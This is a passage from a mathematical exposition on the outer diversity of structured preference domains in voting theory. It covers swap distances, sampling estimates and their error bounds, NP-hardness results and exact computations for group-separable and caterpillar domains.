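The member of D nearest to x is therefore the one farthest from x', and

swap(D, x) = m(m-1)/2 - max over u in D of swap(u, x')

The left side is largest when the largest distance from x' to a member of D is smallest. The ranking farthest from D is therefore the reverse of D's centre, where the centre is the ranking whose largest distance to any member of D is smallest.

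For example, in the single-peaked domain on the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, the ranking c3 c2 c1 c4 is a centre, at most three swaps from each of the eight members. Its reverse, c4 c1 c2 c3, is six swaps from the centre, so it is at least 6 - 3 = 3 swaps from every member. No ranking of the four candidates is farther from the domain.

Dwork and colleagues proved that finding the centre of four rankings is NP-hard in the same work as their result on Kemeny scores, and the 2009 correction covers both proofs. Madarasi proved it for three rankings, so by the reversal argument the farthest ranking is already hard to find for a domain with three members. With two members, the problem is easy because the ranking halfway along a shortest sequence of swaps from one to the other is a centre. For a domain with one ranking of eight candidates and its reverse, the halfway ranking is 14 swaps from each, and no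 ranking is farther from the domain.

Finding the member of D farthest from a given v is a different problem. By the reversal argument, that member is the one nearest to the reverse of v, so any algorithm for the nearest ranking finds it when run on the reverse of v. For v = c1 c4 c2 c3, the reverse is c3 c2 c4 c1, which is single-peaked on the axis above, so it is the farthest member, six swaps from v.

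Faliszewski and colleagues wanted to build domains with high outer diversity by repeatedly adding the ranking farthest from those already chosen. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, so they instead drew 10,000 random rankings one by one and kept only those at least t swaps from every ranking already kept, for values of t from 5 to 25. With eight candidates, this gave nearly the same outer diversity as choosing the same number of rankings entirely at random.

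## Estimating the average distance from random rankings

With few candidates, a computer can find the distance from every ranking to a domain and average the results. With 20 candidates, there are too many rankings for that, so Faliszewski and colleagues measure the distance for a random sample of rankings and use the sample's average as an estimate.

### Exact values by breadth-first search

The exact method starts from the domain and works outwards one swap at a time. Layer 0 contains the members of the domain. The algorithm applies every swap of neighbouring candidates to every member and puts each ranking it hasn't already reached into layer 1. It then does the same with layer 1 to get layer 2, and continues until it has reached all m! rankings.

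Layer i contains exactly the rankings that are i swaps from the domain. Each of these is one swap from some ranking at distance i-1, so the search first reaches it at stage i. The average distance is the sum over all layers of i times the size of layer i, divided by m!.

For the single-peaked domain on the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, layer 0 has eight rankings. Swapping adjacent candidates in c1 c2 c3 c4 gives c2 c1 c3 c4, which is already in layer 0, and c1 c3 c2 c4 and c1 c2 c4 c3, which go into layer 1. The layers have 8, 8, 6 and 2 rankings, which gives the outer diversity of 0.64 calculated earlier.

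Each ranking has m-1 neighbours, and looking one up in a prefix tree takes O(m) steps, so the search takes O(m^2 × m!) time. The later paper by Faliszewski and colleagues on Condorcet domains gives O(m × m!), which requires constant-time look-ups. With eight candidates, the search makes 282,240 look-ups, while comparing all 40,320 rankings with all 128 single-peaked ones would take about 5.2 million full comparisons.

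With 12 candidates, the number of look-ups is about 5.3 billion, which is still feasible for a single domain. With 20 candidates, it is 4.6 × 10^19, which would take almost 1,500 years at a billion look-ups a second. Storing even one bit per ranking would take about 300 petabytes.

When m is very small, the search is fast enough to survey whole families of domains. A Condorcet domain is maximal if no ranking can be added to it without it ceasing to be a Condorcet domain. Faliszewski and colleagues computed the outer diversity of all 256,895 essentially different maximal Condorcet domains with six candidates. The average is 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.021, and the caterpillar domain has the highest value, 0.649. The largest domain, with 45 rankings, has an outer diversity of only 0.538, and size correlates only weakly with outer diversity (0.345).

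The number of candidate triples in which one candidate never comes second among the three predicts outer diversity better, with a correlation of 0.714. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that in a Condorcet domain, any three candidates include one that never comes first among the three, one that never comes second, or one that never comes last. In a single-peaked domain, the candidate between the other two on the axis never comes last. In a group-separable domain, one of the three never comes second.

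### The estimate

For larger m, the method is to draw N rankings v1, ..., vN independently, with all m! rankings equally likely each time, and compute

estimate of ansd(D) = (swap(D, v1) + ... + swap(D, vN)) / N ÷ (m(m-1)/2)

Doubling this and subtracting the result from 1 gives the estimate of outer diversity. Suppose three draws for the single-peaked domain with four candidates give c1 c4 c2 c3, c2 c3 c1 c4 and c1 c3 c2 c4. Their distances are 2, 0 and 1, which average 1. Dividing by 6 gives 0.167, so the estimate of outer diversity is 0.67. The estimate has no systematic error, because the expected distance of a random ranking equals the average over all rankings. Its random error depends on N and how much the distances vary.

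### A guaranteed limit on the error

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error without any knowledge of how the distances are distributed. If N independent values lie in a range of width w, their average differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most

2 × exp(-2 N t^2 / w^2)

This probability is 5% when t = w × √(ln 40 / (2N)), which is 0.043w for N = 1,000.

Here the values are the terms 1 - 2 swap(D, v)/(m(m-1)/2), and their average is the estimate of outer diversity. If the domain contains a ranking and its reverse, the distances from v to those two add up to m(m-1)/2, so the smaller is at most half of that. Every term is then between 0 and 1, so w is 1. For 1,000 sampled rankings, the estimate is within 0.043 of the true outer diversity with at least 95% confidence.

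Most of the domains studied contain such a pair. The single-peaked domain includes the axis and its reverse, and a maximal single-crossing domain starts with one ranking and ends with its reverse. Binary group-separable domains and the circle domain contain the reverse of every member. In a Euclidean domain, voters very far from the candidates in opposite directions rank them in opposite orders.

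The axis with a fork at each end is an exception. According to *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, a domain that is single-peaked on a tree contains a ranking and its reverse only if the tree is an axis. But the forked domain contains two rankings that agree on only two pairs of candidates, so no ranking's distance to it exceeds half the maximum by more than one swap. With eight candidates, this raises the limit on the error only to 0.046.

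Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 in this way would take 18,445 rankings instead of 1,000, because halving the error requires four times as many rankings.

### Why the actual error is smaller

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every distance is at one end of the range or the other. Real distances cluster around their average. This is easiest to work out for a domain whose only member is c1 c2 ... cm. For each candidate, we count the higher-numbered candidates that v ranks above it. These counts form the Lehmer code of v, and their sum is the distance from v to the member. For v = c1 c4 c2 c3, the counts for c1 to c4 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the distance is 2.

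In a random ranking, the counts are independent, and the count for ci is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m-i. The variance of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to k is k(k+2)/12. Adding these variances for k from 0 to m-1 gives the variance of the distance:

m(m-1)(2m+5) / 72

For 20 candidates this variance is 237.5, so the distance has an average of 95 swaps and a standard deviation of 15.4. On the outer diversity scale, the standard deviation of a single term is 0.162. Averaging 1,000 terms divides it by √1000, which gives a standard error of 0.005, so about 95% of estimates are within 0.01 of the true value. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only a margin of 0.086 at the same confidence level, because a domain with one member has no reverse pair, which makes w equal to 2.

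A similar calculation covers every domain. One way to draw a random ranking is to give each candidate an independent random number between 0 and 1 and sort the candidates by these numbers. Redrawing one candidate's number moves only that candidate, so the distance to the domain changes by at most the number of places it moves. The average square of that number is m(m-1)/6. The Efron–Stein inequality states that the variance is at most half the sum of the average squared changes from redrawing each number in turn. The variance of swap(D, v) is therefore at most

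m^2 (m-1) / 12

whatever the domain. For 20 candidates and 1,000 rankings, the standard error of outer diversity is then at most 0.0084. For 1,000 candidates it is at most 0.0012.

The choice of error measure matters for the smallest values. Faliszewski and colleagues estimate the outer diversity for 1,000 candidates at about 0.039 for the single-peaked domain and 0.055 for the circle domain. Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 is larger than the first estimate, so it does not rule out zero. With a standard error of at most 0.0012, both values are clearly above zero and different from each other.

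None of these limits requires N to grow with m!, the number of possible rankings. A sample of 1,000 covers a tiny fraction of the rankings of 20 candidates, but the error depends on the sample's size, not the fraction it covers, as in an opinion poll. As m grows, the variance limit shrinks relative to the maximum distance, so a sample of the same size gives a more precise estimate.

The total work is N times that of computing one distance, so the method is feasible only if each distance is quick to compute. With 1,000 candidates, the single-peaked program fills 500,500 table entries per ranking, or about 500 million for the whole sample. A three-dimensional Euclidean domain with 20 candidates needs nearly twice as many updates per ranking.

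### The domains compared at eight candidates

Faliszewski and colleagues used eight candidates in their main comparison because exact computation is possible at that size and many experiments on elections use that number. The table gives each domain's outer diversity, the average distance this implies (out of a maximum of 28), and the number of rankings exactly one swap away for each member of the domain.

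| Domain | Rankings | Outer diversity | Average distance in swaps | One swap away, per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, three dimensions | 2,311 | 0.724 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Group-separable, caterpillar | 128 | 0.613 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Single-peaked on a circle | 512 | 0.608 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Euclidean, plane | 351 | 0.566 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Single-peaked, axis with forked ends | 496 | 0.522 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
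| Group-separable, balanced | 128 | 0.486 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Largest Condorcet domain | 224 | 0.435 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Single-peaked | 128 | 0.432 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Euclidean, line | 29 | 0.378 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Single-crossing | 29 | 0.368 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| One ranking and its reverse | 2 | 0.232 | 10.8 | 7.0 |

The values for the single-crossing and Euclidean domains are averages over ten randomly drawn domains, with a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The same paper's text gives slightly different values for some of them, such as 0.719 for three-dimensional Euclidean domains and 0.386 for one-dimensional ones.

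Exact computation is useful for close comparisons like the one between the caterpillar and the circle, whose average distances differ by only 0.005. For the caterpillar, an estimate from 1,000 random rankings would have a standard error of about 0.0045, so a single sample of that size could easily put the two in the wrong order.

The last column shows how tightly a domain's members are packed. Each ranking of eight candidates has seven neighbours, which are the rankings one swap away, and the two members of the smallest domain share none. Members of the three-dimensional domain are often one another's neighbours, so the domain has few outside neighbours for its size. But the number of outside neighbours does not determine the average distance. The balanced and single-peaked domains have the same size and the same number of outside neighbours, yet the balanced domain is on average 0.8 swaps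 closer to a random ranking.

Part of the reason is that some single-peaked rankings are almost never the nearest one. Faliszewski and colleagues define the popularity of a member as the number of rankings that are nearest to it, with ties split equally. For the single-peaked domain with four candidates, the 24 rankings divide up like this:

- The axis c1 c2 c3 c4 and its reverse have a popularity of 6 each.
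- The rankings c2 c1 c3 c4, c2 c3 c4 c1, c3 c2 c1 c4 and c3 c4 c2 c1 have 2.5 each.
- The rankings c2 c3 c1 c4 and c3 c2 c4 c1 have 1 each, because each is nearest only to itself. All their neighbours are in the domain too.

In a group-separable domain, every member has the same popularity. Suppose we reverse the pattern of places held by the groups at one node of the tree, keeping the order within each group. At the root of the caterpillar with four candidates, this turns c1 c4 c2 c3 into c4 c2 c3 c1. The reversal swaps the distances contributed by the node's two possible orders and leaves the contributions of all other nodes unchanged. It therefore pairs each ranking nearest to one member with a ranking nearest to the member that has the opposite order at that node, so the two members are equally popular. Changing one node at a time can turn any member into any other, so this holds for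 all members. With a binary tree, each member has a popularity of 3 for four candidates and 315 for eight.

The Euclidean values depend on where the candidates are and where voters may stand. In the table, voters may stand anywhere in space. In their paper on Condorcet domains, Faliszewski and colleagues also limited voters in the plane to the square or disc that contains the candidates. Outer diversity was then higher when the candidates were concentrated near the centre than when they were spread evenly, because more of the regions that correspond to different rankings lay at least partly inside the square or disc. Unexpectedly, it also rose when most candidates were close to the edge. It was lowest when the candidates were spread evenly or shifted moderately towards the edge.

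### From 8 to 20 candidates

For more than eight candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues used samples of 1,000 rankings and repeated each estimate ten times. The standard deviation across the ten runs is barely visible on their plots. For the single-crossing and Euclidean domains, the standard deviation also includes the variation between randomly drawn domains.

As the number of candidates m grows, outer diversity falls much faster in the Euclidean domains than in those whose size grows exponentially. Distances from any fixed ranking become more concentrated around their average, with a standard deviation of 29% of the average for eight candidates and 16% for 20. Very few rankings are then much closer than average to any given member, so a domain needs far more members to keep a random ranking close to one of them. The number of rankings in a Euclidean domain grows only polynomially, which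 is too slow to provide them.

This changes the order of the domains. Faliszewski and colleagues treat the caterpillar and the circle as tied at eight candidates, and find that the caterpillar has higher outer diversity from nine onwards. From 12 candidates on, it is also ahead of the three-dimensional Euclidean domain and has the highest outer diversity of all the domains they compare. With 12 candidates, the caterpillar has 2,048 rankings, while a three-dimensional Euclidean domain can have 34,662. The caterpillar also stays ahead of the balanced domain throughout.

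The plot stops at 20 candidates and omits the circle and the three-dimensional domain at that size. The later paper extends the comparison to 100 candidates. It still uses sampling for the single-peaked and single-crossing domains, but replaces sampling with exact algorithms for the caterpillar, the balanced tree and the star.

### The most diverse sets of a given size

A domain with more rankings usually has higher outer diversity, so it is useful to know the highest outer diversity possible for a set of k rankings. Finding the best set means choosing k of the m! rankings as centres to minimise the total distance from all rankings to their nearest centre. This is a clustering problem known as k-median.

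Faliszewski and colleagues write this as an integer linear program, which minimises a sum under linear constraints on whole-number variables. Each ranking has a variable that records whether it is a centre, and each pair of rankings has one that records whether the first is the centre assigned to the second. There are 518,400 pair variables with six candidates and 1.6 billion with eight.

For larger problems, the method is simulated annealing, which starts with k random rankings and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new random ranking. It keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a worse set, with a probability that depends on how much worse the set is and on a parameter called the temperature. The temperature starts at 0.5 and falls by 5% at each step, so the method accepts worse sets less and less often. It stops after at most 256 steps. With six candidates, the results were almost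 as good as the exact optimum.

With eight candidates, annealing did little better than choosing k rankings at random. Faliszewski and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that both methods gave results close to the best possible. Two short calculations support that conclusion.

The first gives the expected result for random sets. Let P(t) be the probability that a random ranking is at least t swaps from a given one. All k rankings in a random set are that far away with probability P(t)^k, so the expected distance to the nearest is

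P(1)^k + P(2)^k + P(3)^k + ...

up to t = m(m-1)/2. For 128 rankings of eight candidates, this is 4.1 swaps, or an outer diversity of 0.71.

The second gives an upper limit, using a counting argument from Faliszewski and colleagues' paper on Condorcet domains. In a set of 128 rankings, each member is the nearest one for 315 rankings on average. The total distance would be smallest if every member had exactly 315 and these were the 315 rankings closest to it. Any ranking of eight candidates has 1, 7, 27, 76 and 174 rankings at distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes 285, so the other 30 must be at least 5 swaps away. The average distance is therefore at least 3.6 swaps, and outer diversity is at most 0.74.

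| Rankings | Structured domains of this size | Random set, on average | Limit for any set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ranking and its reverse 0.232 | 0.16 | 0.232 |
| 29 | Euclidean on a line 0.378, single-crossing 0.368 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 128 | Caterpillar 0.613, balanced 0.486, single-peaked 0.432 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 351 | Euclidean in the plane 0.566 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 512 | Circle 0.608 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
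| 2,311 | Euclidean in three dimensions 0.724 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

No two rankings cover the space better than a ranking and its reverse. Every larger domain in the table covers it less well than a random set of the same size, and the caterpillar domain comes closest. A random set cannot replace these domains, because its rankings follow no common rule, and a set of 128 will almost certainly allow majority cycles.

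Faliszewski and colleagues repeated the comparison for up to 16 candidates. For sets the same size as single-crossing domains or Euclidean domains in the plane, the highest outer diversity they found kept falling as the number of candidates grew. For sets of 2^(m-1) rankings, the size of the single-peaked and binary group-separable domains, it seemed to level off around 0.7. With 16 candidates, these sets have 32,768 members, and 256 steps of annealing can replace less than 1% of them, so the value found there is essentially that of random sets.

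The same problem arises in data compression. If a sender and a receiver share a list of 128 rankings, the sender can approximately describe any ranking of eight candidates by giving the number of the nearest one on the list. This takes 7 bits instead of the 16 needed for an exact description. *Rate-Distortion for Ranking with Incomplete Information* (2014) studies how short the list can be if the swap distance to the nearest listed ranking must stay within a given limit, either on average or in the worst case. The problem becomes trivial once the limit reaches half the maximum distance, because one ranking is then enough for the average case, and a ranking and its reverse are enough for the worst case.

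Lists can also be surprisingly short for smaller errors. *Compression in the Space of Permutations* (2014) studies the ratio of the number of bits needed to pick a ranking from the list to the number needed to pick one of all m! rankings. As m grows, this ratio tends to zero if the permitted error grows in proportion to m^2, as the maximum distance does, but to one if the error may grow only in proportion to m. This fits the finding that 2^(m-1) rankings can keep outer diversity around 0.7. With 20 candidates, picking one of these 2^19 rankings takes 19 bits, while picking one of all 20! rankings takes 62.

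### Comparison with k-Kemeny scores

The k-Kemeny score of an election is the smallest total distance from its votes to k common rankings, called centres. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* uses this score to study inner diversity, with the domain's members as the votes and the k centres chosen to fit them as well as possible. Outer diversity is based on the same kind of sum, but the domain's members are the centres and the distances are from all m! rankings.

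That paper computed the scores for the same nine kinds of structured domain, again with eight candidates, for each k from 1 to 8. It ranked one domain above another if its members' average distance to the nearest centre was at least as high for every k, and used judgement in some unclear cases. The two measures give these orders, with ties in the same row:

| Place | k-Kemeny scores | Outer diversity |
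|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caterpillar | Euclidean, three dimensions |
| 2 | Euclidean, three dimensions | Caterpillar, circle |
| 3 | Euclidean in the plane, circle | Euclidean in the plane |
| 4 | Forked axis, balanced | Forked axis |
| 5 | Single-peaked | Balanced |
| 6 | Single-crossing, Euclidean on a line | Single-peaked |
| 7 | – | Single-crossing, Euclidean on a line |

The main disagreement is over which domain comes first, and domain size partly explains it. Adding a ranking to a domain can never lower its outer diversity, so it helps the three-dimensional domain to have 18 times as many members as the caterpillar. But k-Kemeny scores are averages over the domain's own members, so adding a ranking can lower them. For example, if a domain contains only a ranking x and its reverse, their average distance to any single centre is 14 swaps. Suppose we add a ranking y that is one swap from x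 and use it as the centre. The distances from y to x, the reverse of x and y itself are 1, 27 and 0 swaps, so the average falls to 9.3.

The caterpillar, balanced and circle domains have the highest possible score for k = 1 because they contain the reverse of every member. For any centre, the distances to a member and to its reverse add up to 28, so the average is exactly 14. The three domains have different scores for larger k.

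The k-Kemeny results are also less certain. Deciding whether two centres can achieve a given score is NP-complete even for elections that are both single-peaked and balanced group-separable, although it takes polynomial time for single-crossing elections. The paper therefore used a local search that starts with random centres and replaces one at a time as long as the score improves. It kept the best result from ten starts and averaged 100 such runs. The search may miss the best centres, so the true scores can be lower than the reported ones.

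The search also has to go through a list of the domain's members, so, unlike sampling, it is impractical for single-peaked and binary group-separable domains with many candidates.

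## What NP-hardness means for the sampled average

According to Faliszewski and colleagues, sampling "requires solving an NP-hard problem" for some natural domains. This is true of their method, which computes the exact distance from every sampled ranking. It doesn't imply that the average distance is hard to estimate, because NP-hardness concerns the worst input rankings rather than the random ones in a sample.

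### Worst-case and average-case difficulty

Xia and Zheng (2020) distinguish three measures of running time in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*. Worst-case time is the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of a given size, and average-case time is the mean over inputs from a given distribution. Smoothed time is the algorithm's mean time on an input that an adversary picks and random noise then changes slightly. A sampler needs only a good average-case time on uniformly random rankings.

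Computing the average also differs from computing the distance because it has far fewer inputs. A hardness proof has to encode many instances of a hard problem as different inputs. For the 4-alignment domain with m candidates per block, there are (4m)! possible input rankings but only one average. A table with one entry for each m, each polynomially many digits long, would therefore contain all the averages. If computing them were NP-hard, then by a theorem Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists think that unlikely.

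### Kemeny scores of four random rankings

The four blocks of a uniformly random ranking contain four independent random rankings of m candidates. An exact sampler for the 4-alignment domain therefore has to compute the Kemeny score of four random rankings for each sample.

The theorems of Xia and Zheng don't settle how hard this is. They proved that for a large class of noise models, no algorithm computes Kemeny rankings in polynomial smoothed time unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly. But their proof relies on a distribution that favours a cycle among three candidates, which the uniform distribution does not, and on having on the order of m^11 voters or more. Their positive result is for an algorithm whose running time grows like 16^d, where d is the average distance between the voters' rankings. That is fast if the voters nearly agree,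 but for random rankings of 15 candidates d is about 52.5, and 16^52.5 is about 10^63.

In *Étude de la médiane de permutations sous la distance de Kendall-Tau*, Milosz (2015) timed an exact branch-and-bound program on uniformly random rankings. The program builds a common ranking one candidate at a time and drops any partial ranking that cannot lead to an optimal one. The table gives its mean running times in seconds.

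| Candidates | Three rankings | Four rankings | Five rankings | Six rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 0.293 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| 14 | 0.010 | 36.9 | 0.010 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 114.8 | 0.010 | 1.1 |

Four rankings are the hardest case here. For a domain with 15 candidates per block, computing 1,000 sampled distances at 115 seconds each would take 32 hours. One reason is that four random rankings split evenly on three-eighths of all candidate pairs, while three or five rankings never tie. As a result, four rankings of 15 candidates have about 14,000 optimal common rankings on average, compared with about six for three or five.

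Milosz's program lists all of these optimal rankings, but a sampler needs only the score they share, so the dynamic program for Kemeny scores is a better choice. With 20 candidates per block, it considers about 10 million combinations of a set and its last candidate, so a sample of 1,000 rankings needs about 10 billion. That is feasible, even though the domain has 80 candidates in total. Each extra candidate per block slightly more than doubles the work.

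Other exact methods are fast only when the voters largely agree. In their paper on nearly group-separable elections, Faliszewski and colleagues list one whose running time grows like 1.53^d, where d is now the Kemeny score. For four random rankings of 15 candidates, the score averages at least 131, and 1.53^131 is about 10^24.

Integer programming can handle more candidates, at least when the rankings are correlated. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, use a yes-or-no variable for the order of each pair of candidates and add constraints that exclude cycles. They first fix the order of every pair for which the majority is large enough to prove that some optimal ranking agrees with it, then solve the program. They tested 2,400 artificial elections with 100 candidates and 5, 10, 15 or 20 voters on a laptop, and the solver finished all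 but four within 300 seconds. Those four had five voters and the most varied rankings.

The rankings in these elections came from the Mallows model, which scatters them around a central ranking. Even in the most varied setting, a ranking's expected distance from the centre is about 39% of the maximum, compared with 50% for a uniformly random ranking. None of the elections had four voters either. The experiment therefore does not show how long the computation would take for a 4-alignment domain with 100 candidates per block.

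If a solver runs out of time on some sampled rankings, leaving them out could bias the average, because hard rankings may have unusual distances. Keeping them and using bounds on their distances is safer.

### Bounds instead of exact distances

The distance from v to any member of a domain is at least the distance from v to the domain. A heuristic that always finds some member of the domain, even a poor one, therefore gives an upper bound on the average distance and a lower bound on outer diversity.

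Faliszewski and colleagues use this idea to prove that the caterpillar domain has an outer diversity above 1/2 for every even number of candidates m. If the caterpillar splits off c1, then c2 and so on, a ranking is admissible exactly when the candidates' numbers first rise and then fall. To reach such a ranking from v, they sort the top half of v in rising order and the bottom half in falling order. Each half is a random ranking of m/2 candidates, so sorting both takes m(m-2)/8 swaps on average. Outer diversity is therefore at least

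1 - (m-2) / (2(m-1))

With eight candidates, this gives an average of 6 swaps and an outer diversity of at least 0.571. The exact values are 5.4 and 0.613.

When the heuristic's average comes from a sample, it also has a sampling error. A larger sample reduces that error but not the heuristic's overshoot. Measuring the overshoot also requires a lower bound on the distances.

For the 4-alignment domain, simple bounds from the two sides almost meet. This calculation is not in the paper by Faliszewski and colleagues, but it follows from their definition of the domain:

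- There are 6m^2 pairs of candidates from different blocks. All members of the domain agree on them, and a random ranking disagrees with half of them, which adds 3m^2 to the average distance.
- For any two candidates within a block, the common order disagrees with at least the minority of the four blocks. The minority has 0, 1 or 2 blocks with probability 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, so each pair adds at least 1.25 on average.
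- For an upper bound, draw v by giving every candidate an independent number from a normal distribution and sorting by these numbers. Then choose the common order by adding up each candidate's four numbers, one from each block. For any two candidates, the difference between their sums has a correlation of 1/2 with the difference in a single block. The common order therefore agrees with that block with probability 1/2 + arcsin(1/2)/π = 2/3, and each pair adds 4/3 on average.

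There are m(m-1)/2 pairs of the second kind, each appearing in all four blocks. On the scale of outer diversity, the bounds become

(1/3) × (m-1)/(4m-1) ≤ outer diversity ≤ (3/8) × (m-1)/(4m-1)

With 20 candidates per block, outer diversity is between 0.080 and 0.090. The two bounds never differ by more than 0.0105, so their midpoint is within about 0.005 of the true value for every m. We get this accuracy without computing any distances, which would be NP-hard.

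### Approximation schemes

For any fixed e > 0, a polynomial-time approximation scheme finds, in polynomial time, a solution whose value is at most 1 + e times the minimum. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found such a scheme for Kemeny scores in 2007.

Suppose that an algorithm never underestimates a distance and overestimates it by a factor of at most 1 + e. The estimate of ansd(D) then rises by at most e × ansd(D), and the estimate of outer diversity falls by at most

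2e × ansd(D) = e × (1 - outer diversity)

which is never more than e. In the 4-alignment domain, the error is smaller still. Only the Kemeny score needs approximating there, and the bounds above show that the shift is less than e/6. An approximation within 6% therefore changes outer diversity by less than 0.01. Together with sampling, the scheme estimates this domain's average to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. This, too, is a consequence of the published results and not a statement by Faliszewski and colleagues.

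The scheme may not be practical, and Milosz notes that several papers consider it only of theoretical interest. He also lists simpler algorithms that guarantee a score at most 8/5 or 11/7 times the minimum, but those guarantees are too weak here because even a factor of 11/7 allows a shift of up to 0.095, as much as the domain's outer diversity.

Typical performance can be much better than the guarantee. Sorting by the sum of four normally distributed numbers, as above, gives an average score at most 6.7% higher than the average minimum. Simulated annealing should do better. Milosz tested a version that moves one candidate at a time, and it found an optimal ranking within a few seconds on every problem that his exact program could solve.

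### A distance that is hard to approximate

Approximation doesn't help with every hard domain. In the Set Cover reduction with n elements and m sets, dividing the distance by n^2 m^2 and rounding down gives the size s of the smallest cover, as long as that cover leaves out at least one set. A good approximation of the distance would therefore give a good approximation of s.

More precisely, an algorithm that approximates the distance within a factor F approximates s within F × (1 + 1/s). The extra factor is close to 1 when s is large, and brute force can find covers of any fixed size. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Set Cover within a factor of (1-δ) ln n, for any δ > 0, unless P = NP. So, under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the distance within a constant factor for every graph and every ranking. Faliszewski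 and colleagues prove only that computing the exact distance is hard, but their construction implies this stronger result.

The hardness result still concerns a very unusual ranking, v. With ten elements, ten sets and a smallest cover of three sets, there are 10,111 candidates, and v is between 30,000 and 40,000 swaps from the domain. The maximum distance between two rankings is about 51 million swaps, so even a tenfold overestimate of v's distance from the domain would change the normalised distance by less than 0.01.

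The average for the same graph is easy to estimate because almost all of the candidates are on the long path p0, p1, p2, .... The path joins the rest of the graph only at p0, so any ranking that is single-peaked on the graph is also single-peaked on the path when restricted to the path candidates. The distance from v to the graph's domain is therefore at least the distance from v's order of the path candidates to an ordinary single-peaked domain. The O(m^2) program computes this lower bound exactly.

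For an upper bound, we can rank the path candidates on top in their nearest single-peaked order, then the set candidates, then the element candidates, one line after another. This ranking is single-peaked on the graph. On average, a random v disagrees with it on half of the pairs that include a candidate outside the path. With ten elements and ten sets, only 2.2% of all pairs include such a candidate, so the two bounds on outer diversity are 0.022 apart. The gap shrinks as the numbers of elements and sets grow.

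### A domain with a hard average

The average distance is easy to estimate for both of these domains, but for some others estimating it even roughly is NP-hard. One can build such domains from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a given logical formula true.

Each of the formula's n variables has two candidates, ai and bi, and counts as true if ai ranks above bi. Other candidates are added to bring the total to M. The domain contains one fixed ranking and every ranking whose truth values make the formula true. Checking whether a ranking belongs to this domain is easy.

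If no truth values make the formula true, the domain contains only the fixed ranking, and its outer diversity is 0. Otherwise, choose some truth values that do. Any ranking can reach the domain by moving ai to the right side of bi for each variable that has the wrong value. This takes fewer than M swaps per variable, or fewer than nM in total, so outer diversity is at least

1 - 4n/(M-1)

With 100n + 1 candidates, this is 0.96. An algorithm that estimates the outer diversity of every such domain to within 0.4 would therefore solve satisfiability. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this, with or without sampling, unless NP = RP.

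In this domain, the answer to the hard question changes the distance from almost every ranking. In the Set Cover graph, the candidates that represent the sets and elements appear in only a small share of the pairs, so they have little effect on the average.

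## Average distances computed exactly

Some domains are regular enough that their average distance can be computed exactly, without sampling. In an October 2026 paper on Condorcet domains, Faliszewski and colleagues do this for every binary group-separable domain and for the star. They also work out what happens to several families of domains as the number of candidates grows.

### Counting positions by their sum

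The distance to a group-separable domain is a sum of terms, one for each node of the tree, so the average distance is the sum of the terms' averages.

Take a node with q candidates below it, t of them under its left child. Only the order of these q candidates matters here, so number their places in v from 1 to q, and let s be the sum of the places that the left group holds. The smallest possible value of s is 1 + 2 + ... + t = t(t+1)/2, when the left group is on top. Swapping a left candidate with a right candidate directly above it lowers s by one, so moving the left group to the top takes s - t(t+1)/2 swaps. The two groups form t(q-t) pairs, and moving the left group to the bottom reverses exactly the pairs that the first option leaves alone. The cost at the node is therefore

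min{ s - t(t+1)/2, t(q-t) + t(t+1)/2 - s }

For v = c1 c4 c2 c3 and the balanced tree that pairs c1 with c2, the left group at the root occupies places 1 and 3. These places sum to 4, so the cost is min{1, 3} = 1, as before.

In a random ranking, every set of t places is equally likely, so the algorithm only has to know how many sets have each sum. Let A(q, t, s) be the number of ways to choose t of the places 1 to q with sum s. Such a set either leaves out place q or includes it, so

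A(q, t, s) = A(q-1, t, s) + A(q-1, t-1, s-q)

starting from A(q, 0, 0) = 1. For the root of the balanced tree with four candidates, there are six sets:

| Places of the left group | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 0 |

The average number of swaps at the root is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0)/6 = 1. The two lower nodes each separate a single pair of candidates and never require a swap, so the average distance is 1 swap and outer diversity is 1 - 2/6, or 0.67. With eight candidates, the root has 70 possible sets and requires 5.2 swaps on average, and the two nodes below it require an average of 1 swap each. The total of 7.2 swaps matches the result of the breadth-first search over all 40,320 rankings.

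The table A has O(m^4) entries, because q and t are at most m and s is O(m^2). Filling it is the slowest step, so the whole computation takes O(m^4) time. For 100 candidates, only about 4.3 million entries are nonzero, and the same table can be used for every binary tree with up to 100 leaves.

### A formula for the caterpillar

In a caterpillar, one of the two groups at each node is a single candidate. If q candidates are below the node, this candidate's place s is equally likely to be any number from 1 to q, and its cost is the number of steps to the nearer end, min{s-1, q-s}. The average of this is

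(q-2)/4 for even q, and (q-2)/4 + 1/(4q) for odd q.

The caterpillar has one such node for each q from 2 to m. Adding them up gives

average distance = (m-1)(m-2)/8 + (1/4) × (1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ...)

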